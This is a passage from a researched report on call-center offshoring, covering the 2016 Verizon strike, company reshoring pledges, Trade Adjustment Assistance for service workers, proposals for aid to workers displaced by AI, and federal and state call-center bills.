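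The agents owed much of this to the technicians who struck alongside them. Days before the deal, Verizon's chief financial officer conceded that replacement workers were concentrating on existing customers and that new installations had dropped significantly, according to Fortune (2016). Agents in Manila could answer calls from Boston, but installations required technicians on site, so Verizon could have withstood a strike by call-center staff alone much more easily. Political support also helped. Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, then competing for the Democratic presidential nomination, both supported the strikers, and Labor Secretary Thomas Perez brought the two sides back to negotiations in mid-May.

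Roger Entner, a telecom analyst, thought Verizon had agreed to a generous contract because it was preparing to leave the landline business, which produced less than 7 percent of its operating income, and would soon pass the cost to someone else. Another analyst doubted this because Verizon had recently invested in a fiber-optic company.

The gains applied only to call centers covered by the contract, and Fortune (2017) reported a year later that Verizon was still closing others. For covered workers, the strike had a lasting effect. Verizon extended the contract in 2018, a year before it was due to expire, and Fortune (2018) judged that avoiding another strike was probably good business.

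### Contacts with Filipino and Indian workers

During the Verizon strike, call-center workers in the Philippines contacted the American strikers first. They worked for contractors handling some of Verizon's customer service and were receiving calls that would normally have gone to American centers. One of them told Pressman that he and his colleagues had looked into why the Americans were striking and got in touch through Facebook.

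The agents also had grievances. Their regular pay was less than $2 an hour. Once the strike began, they had to work a sixth day each week and one or two extra hours on their normal shifts. According to BIEN, a Filipino network of call-center and back-office workers, they did not receive the promised overtime pay. Some agents slowed down on purpose.

CWA sent organizer Tim Dubnau and several strikers to Manila in May. After a rally outside a call center, they tried to visit a Verizon office, and private guards from the building chased their van through the streets on motorcycles. Armed police surrounded the van, and one officer struck its door with his gun. A local labor leader negotiated a truce, and everyone went to a police station, where the police let them go without charges. Verizon dismissed the trip as "a fancy vacation" that the union took while its members were living on strike pay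 of $200 a week.

The visit attracted attention, and Fortune later reported that the confrontation helped persuade Perez to mediate, which is consistent with his stepping in within days.

The contacts continued after the strike, which Bulatlat (2019), a Philippine news site, described as the start of solidarity work between CWA and BIEN. A group of AT&T workers from CWA later went to Manila to meet employees of Alorica, an AT&T contractor, according to Speed Matters' *US, Filipino call center workers meet in Manila, demonstrate global solidarity*. When Philippine authorities arrested Anne Krueger, a BIEN activist who had escorted the 2016 delegation, CWA publicly called for her release, according to Speed Matters' *CWA condemns raid and arrest of trade union organizer Anne Krueger*. The American members also had a practical interest in this work, since better pay in Manila would give AT&T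 and Verizon less reason to move calls there.

The CWU had no such partner in India in 2003. UNITES, the first union for India's call-center and back-office workers, was founded in September 2005. Taylor, D'Cruz and colleagues (2009), in *Indian Call Centres and Business Process Outsourcing*, found that unions had mostly entered British call centers by extending an existing company agreement to a new site. BT and several British financial companies, which recognized unions at home, refused to extend their agreements to India. Agents there also changed employers often, with annual turnover above 100 percent in some companies, and many could raise their pay faster by leaving than by organizing.

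### The charge of xenophobia

Campaigns to keep jobs from going to India or the Philippines can be accused of xenophobia. Union officials usually answered that their quarrel was with the employers. Karen Kosianowska, a CWU branch officer, said in 2003 that the union objected to the work leaving Britain, not to where it was going. She called the Indian centers a "new colonialism" because their staff worked through the night for much lower pay. CWA used more patriotic language in its campaign for Kerry's disclosure bill, but its executive vice president, Larry Cohen, also criticized the companies, which he said wrapped themselves in "red-white-and-blue" while sending jobs overseas.

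The charge is stronger against the campaigns' effects than against what their leaders said. Location disclosure relied on callers to object, and a union cannot control how they do so. Researchers from the University of Kent studied two outsourcing firms in India between 2010 and 2012 and found that agents regularly faced racial abuse from callers who saw them as job thieves, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*. This does not show that union campaigns caused the abuse, since callers had also lived through a recession and years of news coverage about lost jobs, and many were frustrated with poor service.

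### Four pledges and their results

Meanwhile, companies made their own pledges. The Washington Times (2009) carried an Associated Press report on Delta Air Lines' pledge, and Arnott's *UK firms decide it's time to hang up on Indian call centres* covered the one from the British arm of the Spanish bank Santander. BenefitsPRO (2011) reported that Jobs4America, a coalition made up largely of call-center companies, announced its pledge with the chairman of the FCC. Guernsey Press' *BT phone home* (2020) reported that BT had completed its pledge.

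| Date | Promise | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Delta: bring all customer calls back to its own staff in the US | Customers disliked foreign call centers | Calls to India had already stopped; centers in Jamaica and South Africa stayed open, with cuts likely |
| 2011 | Santander UK: answer all 1.5 million monthly calls in Britain and create 500 jobs | Customers preferred British centers | Bank said the change took effect that month |
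| August 2011 | Jobs4America: create 100,000 US call-center jobs in two years | Broadband made American and home-based agents practical | Coalition counted more than 176,000, using data for the whole industry |
| 2018 agreement, due by the end of 2020 | BT: answer all customer service calls in Britain and Ireland | Better, more personal service after complaints about Indian and Philippine centers | Met by January 2020; BT counted about 2,000 new jobs |

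### Complaints, costs and political favors

Customer complaints best explain Delta's decision. Its chief executive, Richard Anderson, told employees that customers were "not shy" about saying they disliked foreign call centers. The airline had said in 2004 that outsourcing some of its call-center work saved about $25 million a year, and it was giving up at least part of that during a financial crisis. But the crisis also made the decision easier, because fewer people were calling to book flights.

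Santander had a similar motive. A ranking had placed it third worst in Britain for customer service, and its chief executive, Ana Botin, was trying to repair its reputation. By then a British call center had become a selling point, and Royal Bank of Scotland advertised the fact that it had never moved its centers abroad.

Claudia Hathway, editor of the trade magazine Call Centre Focus, did not believe companies were returning because of customers. She told Arnott that "rising costs are the true reason." Indian call-center wages were set to rise 12 percent that year, and as many as 35 percent of agents quit annually. New Call Telecom, a small phone company that moved its center from Mumbai to Burnley the same month, cited costs, which it said had reached "absolute parity," according to HRZone.

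Wages alone cannot explain that parity, because Indian pay started so low. The extra expense must have come largely from other things, such as recruiting and training replacements for people who quit and managing a center thousands of miles away. Area Development's *U.S. Call Center/Back Office Operations Regaining Lost Ground* (2011), an American trade article, put yearly turnover in the main offshore countries at 70 to 80 percent, up from 10 to 20 percent a decade earlier. It relied on research by Site Selection Group, a consultancy that helps companies choose call-center locations.

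American companies were already moving call-center work back to the United States before Jobs4America made its pledge. Telecompetitor's *FCC Chairman Pushes Broadband, Call Center Opportunity* reported a survey of 100 finance chiefs in which the share of firms with offshore call centers or help desks fell from 35 percent in 2009 to 12 percent in 2011. The small sample makes these figures imprecise, but the fall is large. The article also repeated a claim by Novo 1, a coalition member that sold American call-center services, that a company saved about 15 percent by returning a call-center job to the United States.

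Political favors are harder to document. The clearest case is Jobs4America, where both sides stood to gain from the announcement. FCC chairman Julius Genachowski gave the companies national publicity at a new center in Jeffersonville, Indiana, and used the occasion to promote his plans for broadband and wireless spectrum. According to Next TV's *FCC Chair Promotes Broadband Contact Center Coalition*, the members also sent calls abroad. Publicity is a weak inducement, however, and Genachowski could only say that he expected the companies to deliver. A regulator reviewing a merger has much more power, because it can refuse permission or make the job promise a condition of approval.

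### Which jobs were new

Jobs4America's pledge had little or no measurable effect on job growth, because the industry was already growing at the promised rate. When the coalition made the pledge, it estimated that American call centers were adding 4,000 jobs a month, according to Converge Digest's *Jobs4America*. That rate would add 96,000 jobs in two years. The coalition also estimated that call centers had added over 18,000 jobs in the latest quarter, and Site Selection Group had counted a net gain of more than 74,000 call-center and back-office jobs in 2010. At either of these faster rates, the industry would have added more than 140,000 jobs by the deadline.

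The coalition, which called itself jobs4america, then measured its success with industry-wide figures. It claimed over 176,000 new jobs for its first two years. These totals came from Site Selection Group's records of openings and closures, and they included expansions by companies such as Comcast and Nationwide Insurance. The bookkeeping was also careless, as the announcement for the second quarter of 2014 (jobs4america, 2014) reported a net gain of 16,395 jobs but gave 2012 dates for the largest closures.

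Even the launch figures differed between reports. BenefitsPRO described 4,000 jobs as the nationwide goal of one member, Aegis, while Converge Digest and Telecompetitor placed all 4,000 in St. Lucie, Florida. Some members probably did create jobs in the United States that would otherwise have gone to Manila, but those jobs can't be separated out from the coalition's totals.

Delta gave no figure for new American agents, so it is impossible to tell how many jobs, if any, its pledge created. Call volume was falling, and the returning work may only have kept existing staff busy.

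Santander's figure of 500 jobs is more credible, because the bank named the cities and the calls had previously gone to Bangalore and Pune. Whether complaints or costs drove the decision, Britain would not have had those jobs if the calls had stayed in India. But they mostly replaced earlier losses. When the bank, then called Abbey, moved calls to India in 2003, it closed centers in Bradford, Derby and Warrington, affecting about 400 jobs, according to Information Age's *Santander to move call centres from India to UK*. The new jobs went to Glasgow, Leicester and Liverpool rather than the three places that had lost centers, and Britain's net gain after eight years was about 100 jobs.

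BT kept its promise but exaggerated the number of new jobs. Of the 1,000 jobs it announced in January 2016, 500 went to agency workers moving to permanent contracts, according to CWU (2016). In 2018 BT said it was creating more than 1,000 permanent roles and would offer them to everyone then working on contract at its consumer sites. The roles it listed by site add up to 1,047, and the CWU expected agency staff to receive about 900 offers.

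BT also reported 1,100 roles from the year before. Together the two figures come close to the 2,000 jobs it claimed in 2020, so perhaps half of those jobs went to people already answering BT's calls. These workers benefited from permanent contracts, which the union had sought for years, but the contracts did not increase the number of people at work. The 600 extra staff in the 2018 agreement are a better estimate of the jobs that deal created, because the CWU listed them separately from the agency conversions.

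Verizon's 1,300 jobs are the most plausibly new, at least as a contractual commitment. The company had entered the talks asking for freedom to send more calls abroad, and the strike made it promise the opposite. BT's record shows no such direct reversal, and its promise covered only calls from households. In its division for business customers, BT put 11 people on a complaints team at risk of layoff and moved their work to Delhi, citing lower wages in India and the Delhi team's efficiency, according to CWU's *Shameless BT Enterprise announces jobs export to India and redundancies*.

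## 2002 to 2022: aid for displaced service workers

Most agents whose centers closed had no strike settlement or company pledge to protect them. Haveman and Shatz had cited a federal program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, as a cheaper alternative to contract bans. Congress created it in 1962 for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, and has usually renewed it alongside laws that opened the country to more trade. Until 2009, the program excluded nearly all call-center agents.

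### How a claim worked

Laid-off workers had to apply as a group, through a two-page petition that they, their union, their employer or a state agency sent to the Department of Labor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021). The department then investigated whether foreign trade had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Under the rules in force until mid-2021, petitioners could show that the workers' employer had lost sales or cut output while competing imports rose. Alternatively, they could show that the employer had moved the work to another country or had started buying the same service from a foreign supplier.

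If the department agreed, it certified everyone the employer laid off from one year before the petition to two years after the ruling. Each worker then applied for benefits at a local job center. A group that the department turned down could ask it to reconsider or could sue in the U.S. Court of International Trade.

Certified workers could get free training and, once their state unemployment benefits ran out, weekly income support equal to their last unemployment payment. State benefits and income support together could last 130 weeks if the worker stayed in training. In 2019 the highest weekly state benefit for a worker without dependents ranged from $240 in Arizona to $795 in Massachusetts. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. An agent whose pay fell from $31,000 to $25,000 would have received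 $3,000 a year. A tax credit covered 72.5 percent of health insurance premiums.

People who finished training in 2019 had spent an average of 459 days in it, at a cost of $15,087 each. In 2021, only 51 percent of participants received training and 11 percent received the wage supplement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023).

### Why a phone call was not an "article"

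Until 2009, workers could qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance only if their employer produced an "article." In March 2009, workers at APAC Customer Services in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which answered calls for health, finance and travel companies, petitioned for aid. The Department of Labor's *Negative Determination Regarding Eligibility To Apply For Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2009) rejected them on April 30 because APAC made no article and the agents did not support a company that did. The department did not consider where the calls had gone. According to GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), the department certified about two-thirds of petitions, and the lack of an article seems to have accounted for about 40 percent of the refusals.

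Programmers were the first to challenge the rule. Computer Sciences Corporation moved production of its insurance software from East Hartford, Connecticut, to India and laid off four employees, who petitioned for aid in September 2003. The department refused them four times. It first held that they did not make an article. It then held that they made software, but that the company had neither moved production nor imported a competing product. Later it returned to its first reason. In January 2006 a judge called the department's insistence that software be on a physical disc to count as an article "arbitrary and capricious," according to CRN's *In A Reversal, Feds Says Outsourced Programmers Are Eligible For Assistance*.

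That March, the Labor Department relented and agreed to treat software as an article regardless of how it was delivered, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Former Employees of Computer Sciences Corporation v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2006). This helped programmers but not phone agents, who did not produce software.

According to CWA's *Stimulus Extends Trade Assistance Benefits to Service Workers*, the union's customer service members had lobbied Congress for equal treatment, and the 2009 stimulus law granted it. The change took effect on May 18, less than three weeks after the APAC refusal, but Congress then reversed itself repeatedly.

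| Rules from | Could service workers qualify? |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Only if their work supported a product |
| May 2009 | Yes |
| Early 2011 | No |
| October 2011 | Yes |
| January 2014 | No |
| June 2015 | Yes, and the department reconsidered petitions refused since January 2014 |
| July 2021 | No |
| July 2022 | The department could certify no new groups of any kind |

A worker's chances therefore depended partly on the date of the layoff. In June 2011 agents in Morganfield, Kentucky, who had no union, petitioned for aid on their own after Sykes Enterprises announced that it was moving 96 telemarketing jobs abroad. The department turned them down that summer because they were service workers, according to The Fiscal Times. Had they applied a year earlier or later, their industry would have been eligible.

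The House passed bills to extend the program in 2021 and 2022, but the Senate's versions left the extension out. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the Department of Labor could not legally conduct, according to its *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025). The department's earlier *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) lists a Colorado petition covering 370 workers at TTEC and a Georgia petition covering 290 at Teleperformance, both call-center contractors. The petitioners supplied those numbers, and nobody has checked whether the jobs went abroad.

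### T-Mobile, 2012

T-Mobile announced in March 2012 that it would close seven of its 24 American call centers by the end of June. Those seven centers employed about 3,300 people, and CWA counted all the jobs as lost. The company expected to fill up to 1,400 positions at its other centers and invited the displaced agents to transfer, so its *T‑Mobile to Streamline Customer Service Operations from 24 to 17 Facilities Nationwide* (2012) put the net loss at 1,900.

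T-Mobile said it needed to cut costs. The Associated Press (2012) also cited weak demand, since the company had lost a net 802,000 contract customers in the previous quarter and its centers were getting fewer calls. CWA blamed offshoring, and on April 19 it petitioned on behalf of the workers at all seven centers.

The union had gathered evidence from workers in the United States and abroad. According to CWA, call-center workers in the Philippines and Central America described handling large numbers of T-Mobile calls. American employees swore affidavits that work was going overseas. The union also supplied foreign contractors' job advertisements that mentioned T-Mobile and emails in which one center asked for volunteers to train Philippine workers.

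The department certified the workers on July 11. It found that T-Mobile had acquired competing services from a foreign country and that this had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Later that month it extended the certification to administrative staff at the company's headquarters. The Department of Labor's *Amended Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply for Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2012) names the Philippines as the source of the services. According to BGR (2012), a T-Mobile spokesman said the company was "surprised" because, in its view, the facts did not show that these employees' work had gone offshore. The spokesman also said T-Mobile had long used partners in the United States and abroad.

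The spokesman's second point is a weak defense, because a company that has always used foreign contractors can still send them more calls. But the ruling proves less about the 3,300 jobs than the union's headline, "U.S. Labor Dept. Confirms that T-Mobile USA Offshores Work," might suggest. It contains no estimate of how many calls moved and no discussion of the lost subscribers. The department only had to find that offshoring was one important cause.

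### Effects on votes and earnings

Business groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the program because they believed compensating people hurt by trade kept free trade politically possible. The political scientist Yotam Margalit tested part of that idea in *Costly Jobs* (2011). He used data from the aid program to compare trade-related layoffs in American counties with changes in the vote for the incumbent in presidential elections. Voters punished incumbents substantially more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially through offshoring, than for jobs lost for other reasons. Between 1996 and 2004, the penalty was smaller where the government had certified more of the affected workers for aid.

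Compensation seems to have softened the reaction, although counties with many certified workers may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote. Most service workers were ineligible in those years, so the evidence comes largely from places that lost factories. Aid for call-center workers might not have had the same effect.

Researchers disagree about whether the program raised earnings. Peter Schochet and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica evaluated it for the Labor Department in 2012 by matching participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Participants earned less than the comparison group over the next four years, partly because many were in training, and still earned less in the fourth year.

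The economist Benjamin Hyman found a more favorable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Petitions reach the department's investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approve more than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who differed mainly in which investigator handled their case. Those who got aid earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more per year.

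Hyman's design is better at ruling out hidden differences between the groups, such as when a participant comes from a harder-hit industry than the person matched with them. It also follows people long enough to measure the benefits of training. But it measures the effect only on borderline cases, which a strict investigator would have refused. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation, which called the program "ineffective and costly," could still point out that the gain did not last.

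### What an AI program would have to prove

Trade Adjustment Assistance was not meant for workers replaced by machines. The Senate committee that reported the 1974 law listed "technological factors," recessions and domestic competition among the causes of layoffs it did not intend to cover. The D.C. Circuit's 1978 decision in *United Glass and Ceramic Workers of North America v. Marshall* shows how officials tried to separate the different causes of layoffs.

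A sheet-glass plant in Mount Vernon, Ohio, had closed in 1976, during a slump in construction and car making and while a newer kind of glass was taking its market. Investigators surveyed the plant's customers and found that those who had bought less from it and more from abroad accounted for less than 8 percent of the surveyed sales, and the department refused aid. The unions objected that imports also hurt the plant indirectly, by forcing its American rivals to cut prices. The judges admitted that the survey was "not a very sophisticated test" but could think of no better one, and upheld the refusal.

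When a job loss has several causes, the wording of the eligibility test matters greatly. The 1962 law required trade to be a "major cause," which officials took to mean greater than all other causes combined. The U.S. Code's *Group eligibility requirements* now require only a cause that is "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause."

Suppose a company closes a center with 500 agents. Software replaces 200 of them, a Manila contractor replaces 150, and the other 150 are no longer needed because customers have left. Under the 1962 test, nobody would qualify for trade aid, or for AI aid on the same terms, because no single cause accounts for more than half the job losses. Under the looser test and the 2015 rules, the Manila contract would probably count as important. The department would then certify all 500 agents, including the 200 replaced by software, but without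 the contract none of them would get aid.

An aid program for AI displacement built on the looser test would reverse the outcome, making the whole group eligible because of the software. To apply the test, an investigator would need to know how many calls the center received before and after the change, how many the software completed without an agent, and how many went to other sites or contractors. The employer and its suppliers hold nearly all of those records. CWA could ask agents in Manila what calls they were taking, but no worker could give a similar account of calls that software answers. At best, American staff might be able to describe helping to test the software.

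Offshoring and automation can also be hard to separate as causes of job loss, even with full records. A foreign contractor whose agents use AI needs fewer agents, so one contract can involve both. A program that starts with a group of laid-off workers would also miss jobs that a company cuts by not replacing people who quit.

### Proposals since 2025

Congress has mostly proposed to study AI job displacement or pay for training. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organization GovAI, counted six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly for data collection and training. GovAI questioned whether anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

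The bill closest to the trade program is the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in December 2025. It would order a study to design a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program," according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. It would also require employers to state in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it. In 1974, the Senate committee doubted that anyone could realistically apply a percentage of causation. Congress.wiki's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* lists no action on the bill since its introduction.

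The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, from Democratic Senators Dick Durbin and Raphael Warnock and Democratic Representative Brad Schneider, would fund training for workers at risk from AI, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). It would add $40 million a year through 2030 to existing grants for displaced workers, according to Congress.wiki's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026*. The page lists no action on the bill since February. At the trade program's 2019 training cost per person, $40 million would train about 2,650 people a year, fewer than worked in T-Mobile's seven centers. The trade program received $634 million in 2021.

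The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a bill from another Democrat, Mark Warner of Virginia, would base eligibility on labor-market indicators, so workers would not have to prove that AI was the sole or primary cause of their job loss. It would pay for training accounts and limited transition aid. PolicySoup's *S. 5055 (119th)* describes what appears to be the same bill, introduced on July 21, 2026, and referred to the Finance Committee. Indicators would spare workers an investigation like the one in the T-Mobile case, but they could miss a single closure in a region where hiring is otherwise strong.

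In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed the proposal.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason." Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill along those lines on October 23, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as cosponsors. According to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), it would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks, double the usual maximum, when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Job losses confined to call centers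 would be unlikely to push the rate that high, so displaced agents might get better basic benefits but not the longer ones.

Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, has instead proposed reviving the old program. Her March 2026 bill, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, would restore the rules in effect on June 30, 2021, and let a single worker file a petition, according to CongressDocket. Call-center workers could qualify again, but only if they showed that trade had contributed importantly to their layoffs.

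## 2007 to 2023: federal bills that failed, state laws that passed

Jason Altmire, a first-term Democrat from Pennsylvania, revived John Kerry's disclosure idea in March 2007. His House bill, the *Call Center Consumer's Right to Know Act* (2007), would have required American corporations to have every call-center employee state their physical location at the start of each call. Companies would also have had to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) each year whether they had complied. Like Kerry's bill, it did not define "physical location."

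According to ProPublica, the Call Center Consumer's Right to Know Act attracted 48 cosponsors, nearly all Democrats, and got a subcommittee hearing in September 2008. None of its successors through 2024 got a hearing.

Jeff Rechenbach, CWA's secretary-treasurer, told the subcommittee that a shirt's label says where it was made and that callers deserved the same information. According to CWA's *Call Center Right-to-Know Bill Can Save Jobs, Improve Service*, he also asked that callers have the right to be transferred to an agent in the United States. He said the union had brought 5,000 AT&T call-center jobs back through bargaining, but that too few Americans had union contracts for this to become a trend.

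Tim Searcy, head of the American Teleservices Association, testified for the industry (Searcy 2008, *H.R. 1776 on Location Disclosure and Contact Center Certification*). He argued that every extra disclosure lengthened calls and raised costs, and that such costs were already leading firms to consider "automation only, or offshore solutions." But he said his members would support a law requiring agents to give their location when a caller asked.

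That offer would have given interested callers most of what the bill promised, but it would not have served the union's other purpose. When Altmire introduced the bill, CWA had explained that it also wanted to draw public attention to how much work was moving overseas. The subcommittee took no further action. Altmire tried again in 2009 with only 13 cosponsors, according to ProPublica.

### Schumer's 25-cent tax

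In June 2010 Senator Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, proposed a tax of 25 cents on each customer service call that a company sent abroad. His proposal would also have required companies to tell callers which country their call was going to and to report how many calls they sent overseas, according to WNYC's *Schumer Introduces Bill Slowing Call Center Outsourcing*.

The tax was small compared with the savings. If an agent took six calls an hour, the tax would have added $1.50 to the hourly cost. The pay gap between American and Philippine agents in 2012 was about $13.50 an hour. Companies kept only part of that gap, so the tax might have changed some close decisions, but probably not many. It also invited a trade dispute, because it exempted American calls. The commentary *U.S. Discrimination against Foreign Call Centers* called it Schumer's "personal trade war."

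The bill Schumer introduced that September left out the tax and would have required disclosure only when an agent was abroad. ProPublica's *Notification of Origin of Telecommunications and Internet Consumer Exchanges Act of 2010* lists four cosponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Schumer reintroduced it in 2011 with fellow Democrats Bob Casey of Pennsylvania and Claire McCaskill of Missouri. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Senate Bill Requires Disclosure of Offshore Customer Service Location* (2011), a company that defied an FTC order to comply could have paid up to $10,000 per violation.

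### Notice, list, lost money, disclosure, transfer

Tim Bishop, a New York Democrat, and David McKinley, a West Virginia Republican, introduced a much tougher bill in December 2011. The first provision of *The United States Call Center Worker and Consumer Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2011) would have required companies with at least 50 call-center employees, not counting part-timers, to notify the Labor Department 120 days before closing a center and moving its work abroad, or before moving at least 30 percent of its call volume there. Companies that failed to do so would have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day.

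The department would then have put the company on a public list for up to three years. The company would have been ineligible for federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years after it was listed. Officials could have waived the ban if it would threaten national security, harm the environment or cause substantial job losses in the United States. Agencies awarding contracts would have had to give preference to American employers that were not on the list.

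The bill's other provisions applied to businesses of any size. Foreign agents would have had to state their location at the start of each call and transfer any caller who asked to an agent in the United States. Companies would have had to certify their compliance to the FTC every year.

Altmire's bill, like Kerry's, relied entirely on customers to object. Under Bishop's bill, a company could lose federal money even if no customer objected, and a caller who did object could get an American agent without changing companies. The industry lawyer Joseph Sanscrainte had complained about a similar transfer rule in a Florida proposal in 2005. He estimated in *Legislators Weigh In on In-Bound* that rerouting a call would cost twice as much as the original call.

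The financial penalty had a large gap because a ban on future federal grants would not have recovered state and local subsidies that companies had already received. T-Mobile had accepted $61 million in such subsidies for the seven centers it closed in 2012, and Hewlett-Packard about $43 million for its center in Conway, Arkansas, according to the Communications Workers of America.

Later versions of the bill closed some loopholes. By 2024, according to *The United States Call Center Worker and Consumer Protection Act* (2024) from Senator Bob Casey's office, the notice requirement also covered companies that gave the work to a contractor who moved it abroad. Companies would stay on the list for five years but could get off early by bringing back as many jobs as they had moved. All call-center work on federal contracts would have to be done in the United States. The version introduced in 2025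 also covers AI.

### Who sponsored the bills and how far they got

The table combines bill records from ProPublica and LegiScan. The ProPublica records are *United States Call Center Worker and Consumer Protection Act* and those for the 2016, 2017 House, 2017 Senate, 2019 and 2021 versions. The LegiScan records are *United States Call Center Worker and Consumer Protection Act of 2012* and those for the 2013 and 2024 versions. LegiScan's sponsor counts include the lead sponsor, while ProPublica's include only cosponsors.

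| Year | Bill | Supporters | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Altmire, House | About 46 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Subcommittee hearing, 2008 |
| 2009 | Altmire, House | 11 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Subcommittee, no hearing |
| 2010 | Schumer, Senate | 4 Democrats | Committee |
| 2011 | Call Center Worker Act, House | 132 Democrats, 8 Republicans | Lost procedural vote, 2012 |
| 2012 | Same, Senate | 4 Democrats, 1 Republican | Committee |
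| 2013 | Same, House | 53 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Subcommittee, no hearing |
| 2016 | Same, House | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Subcommittee, no hearing |
| 2017 | Same, House | 108 Democrats, 11 Republicans | Subcommittee, no hearing |
| 2017 | Same, Senate | 19 Democrats | Introduced |
| 2019 | Same, House | 130 Democrats, 7 Republicans | Subcommittee, no hearing |
| 2021 | Same, House | 77 Democrats, 5 Republicans | Subcommittee, no hearing |
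| 2024 | Same, House | Both parties | Sent to four committees |

Casey also introduced Senate versions in 2013 and 2016, which stopped at the Commerce Committee, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.515 in Other Congresses*.

The 2012 vote was the only time either chamber voted on taking up one of these bills. The House majority controls which bills reach the floor, but members first vote on whether to end debate on the rules for considering a bill. If the majority loses that vote, the minority can propose different rules. On June 19, 2012, during debate on a public lands bill, Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, tried to use this procedure to bring Bishop's bill to the floor.

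She lost by 238 votes to 178, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2578, Conservation and Economic Growth Act* (2012). McKinley voted against taking up his own bill, as did Altmire, who had sponsored the 2007 one. Bishop had told the House that seven Republicans sponsored the bill, but only one, Walter Jones of North Carolina, voted with the Democrats.

The result is weak evidence of what members thought of call centers, because parties expect their members to vote together on procedure. House Democrats routinely made such attempts. The day after the call-center vote, they lost a similar one on student loans, according to their list of these motions, *What is a Motion on Ordering the Previous Question on the Rule?*. The union treated the vote as campaign material. "Now we have a recorded vote on this critical issue," its legislative director said in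 CWA's *Republican Led House Refuses to Take Up Call Center Bill*, adding that members would remember it in the fall elections.

### Why cosponsors did not produce a vote

The Republican names on these bills made them look more bipartisan than they were. Republicans made up at most about a tenth of the cosponsors on any version with more than 20 cosponsors. The 2011 bill had the most cosponsors, 140, but that was still far short of the 218 votes needed to pass the House.

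The bill failed partly because Republicans controlled the committees. Rob Bishop, a Utah Republican, said while speaking against Slaughter's motion that the bill had not had a hearing in any committee. Skipping the committee stage also hurt the drafting. The 2011 text refers to the wrong subsection when it describes the list, an error that committee staff would normally catch.

Republican control cannot be the whole explanation. Democrats ran the House from 2019 to 2022 and held no hearing, even though more than half of them cosponsored the 2019 version. They also ran the Senate when Casey introduced his 2012 and 2013 bills. Leaders of both parties could have scheduled the bill but gave it low priority.

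Weak public pressure probably explains why the federal bills failed. In the 2012 debate Tim Bishop cited polls in which over half of Americans said they resented businesses that sent jobs abroad, but that did not mean they would switch banks or change their votes over it. Guta (2013), in *Industry Watchers Say Anti-Offshoring Bill Will Have Little Impact*, predicted that such bills would keep failing until consumers demanded American call centers. The White House also showed little interest. In 2017 a group of Democratic lawmakers wrote to President Trump, who had campaigned against offshoring, to ask for action on call centers, but they received no reply, Pressman (2017) reported in *Senators Prepare New Bill to Preserve Call Center Jobs*.

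Supporters tried to broaden the bills' appeal by warning that foreign call-center agents could steal customers' bank or medical details. The warning had some basis, since undercover journalists had found people in foreign call centers offering such data for sale. But several of the union's most alarming cases involved criminals who were unlikely to obey a disclosure law, such as those behind a California debt-collection scam that used Indian call centers to collect more than $5.2 million.

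The number of unionized workers was also small. In 2008 CWA represented 150,000 customer service representatives, about 7 percent of the occupation, mainly at companies such as AT&T and Verizon, where the union could win job commitments through bargaining. The agents who most needed a law worked for non-union contractors.

Business opposition seems to have mattered less than these other factors. At the 2008 hearing, the industry resisted mandatory disclosure but accepted a weaker version. After 2011, companies presumably had little need to fight the bill because nobody was scheduling it.

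### State relocation-notice laws

State legislators had more success. They introduced more than 20 call-center relocation bills in about three years (Clark, 2020, *New York and New Jersey Join Growing Ranks of States*). California's governor vetoed one in 2019, and Colorado passed a law that only required the state to publish data on call-center jobs. Other states adopted the core of the federal bill, which required companies to give notice of relocation, put those that relocated on a list and cut off their public funding. They left out its requirements that agents disclose their location and transfer calls.

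The table uses Clark's comparison for Alabama and Nevada. For the other states, it uses official or statutory texts: the New York State Senate's *List of relocated call centers* (2020), the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *New Jersey Call Center Jobs Act* and, for Connecticut, Justia's *Relocation of call center to foreign country* (2023).

| State, start date | What requires notice | Notice | Fine for not giving notice | State aid |
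|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, September 2019 | Moving a center, or 30% of its volume, out of state | 120 days | Up to $10,000 a day | Repay; none for 5 years |
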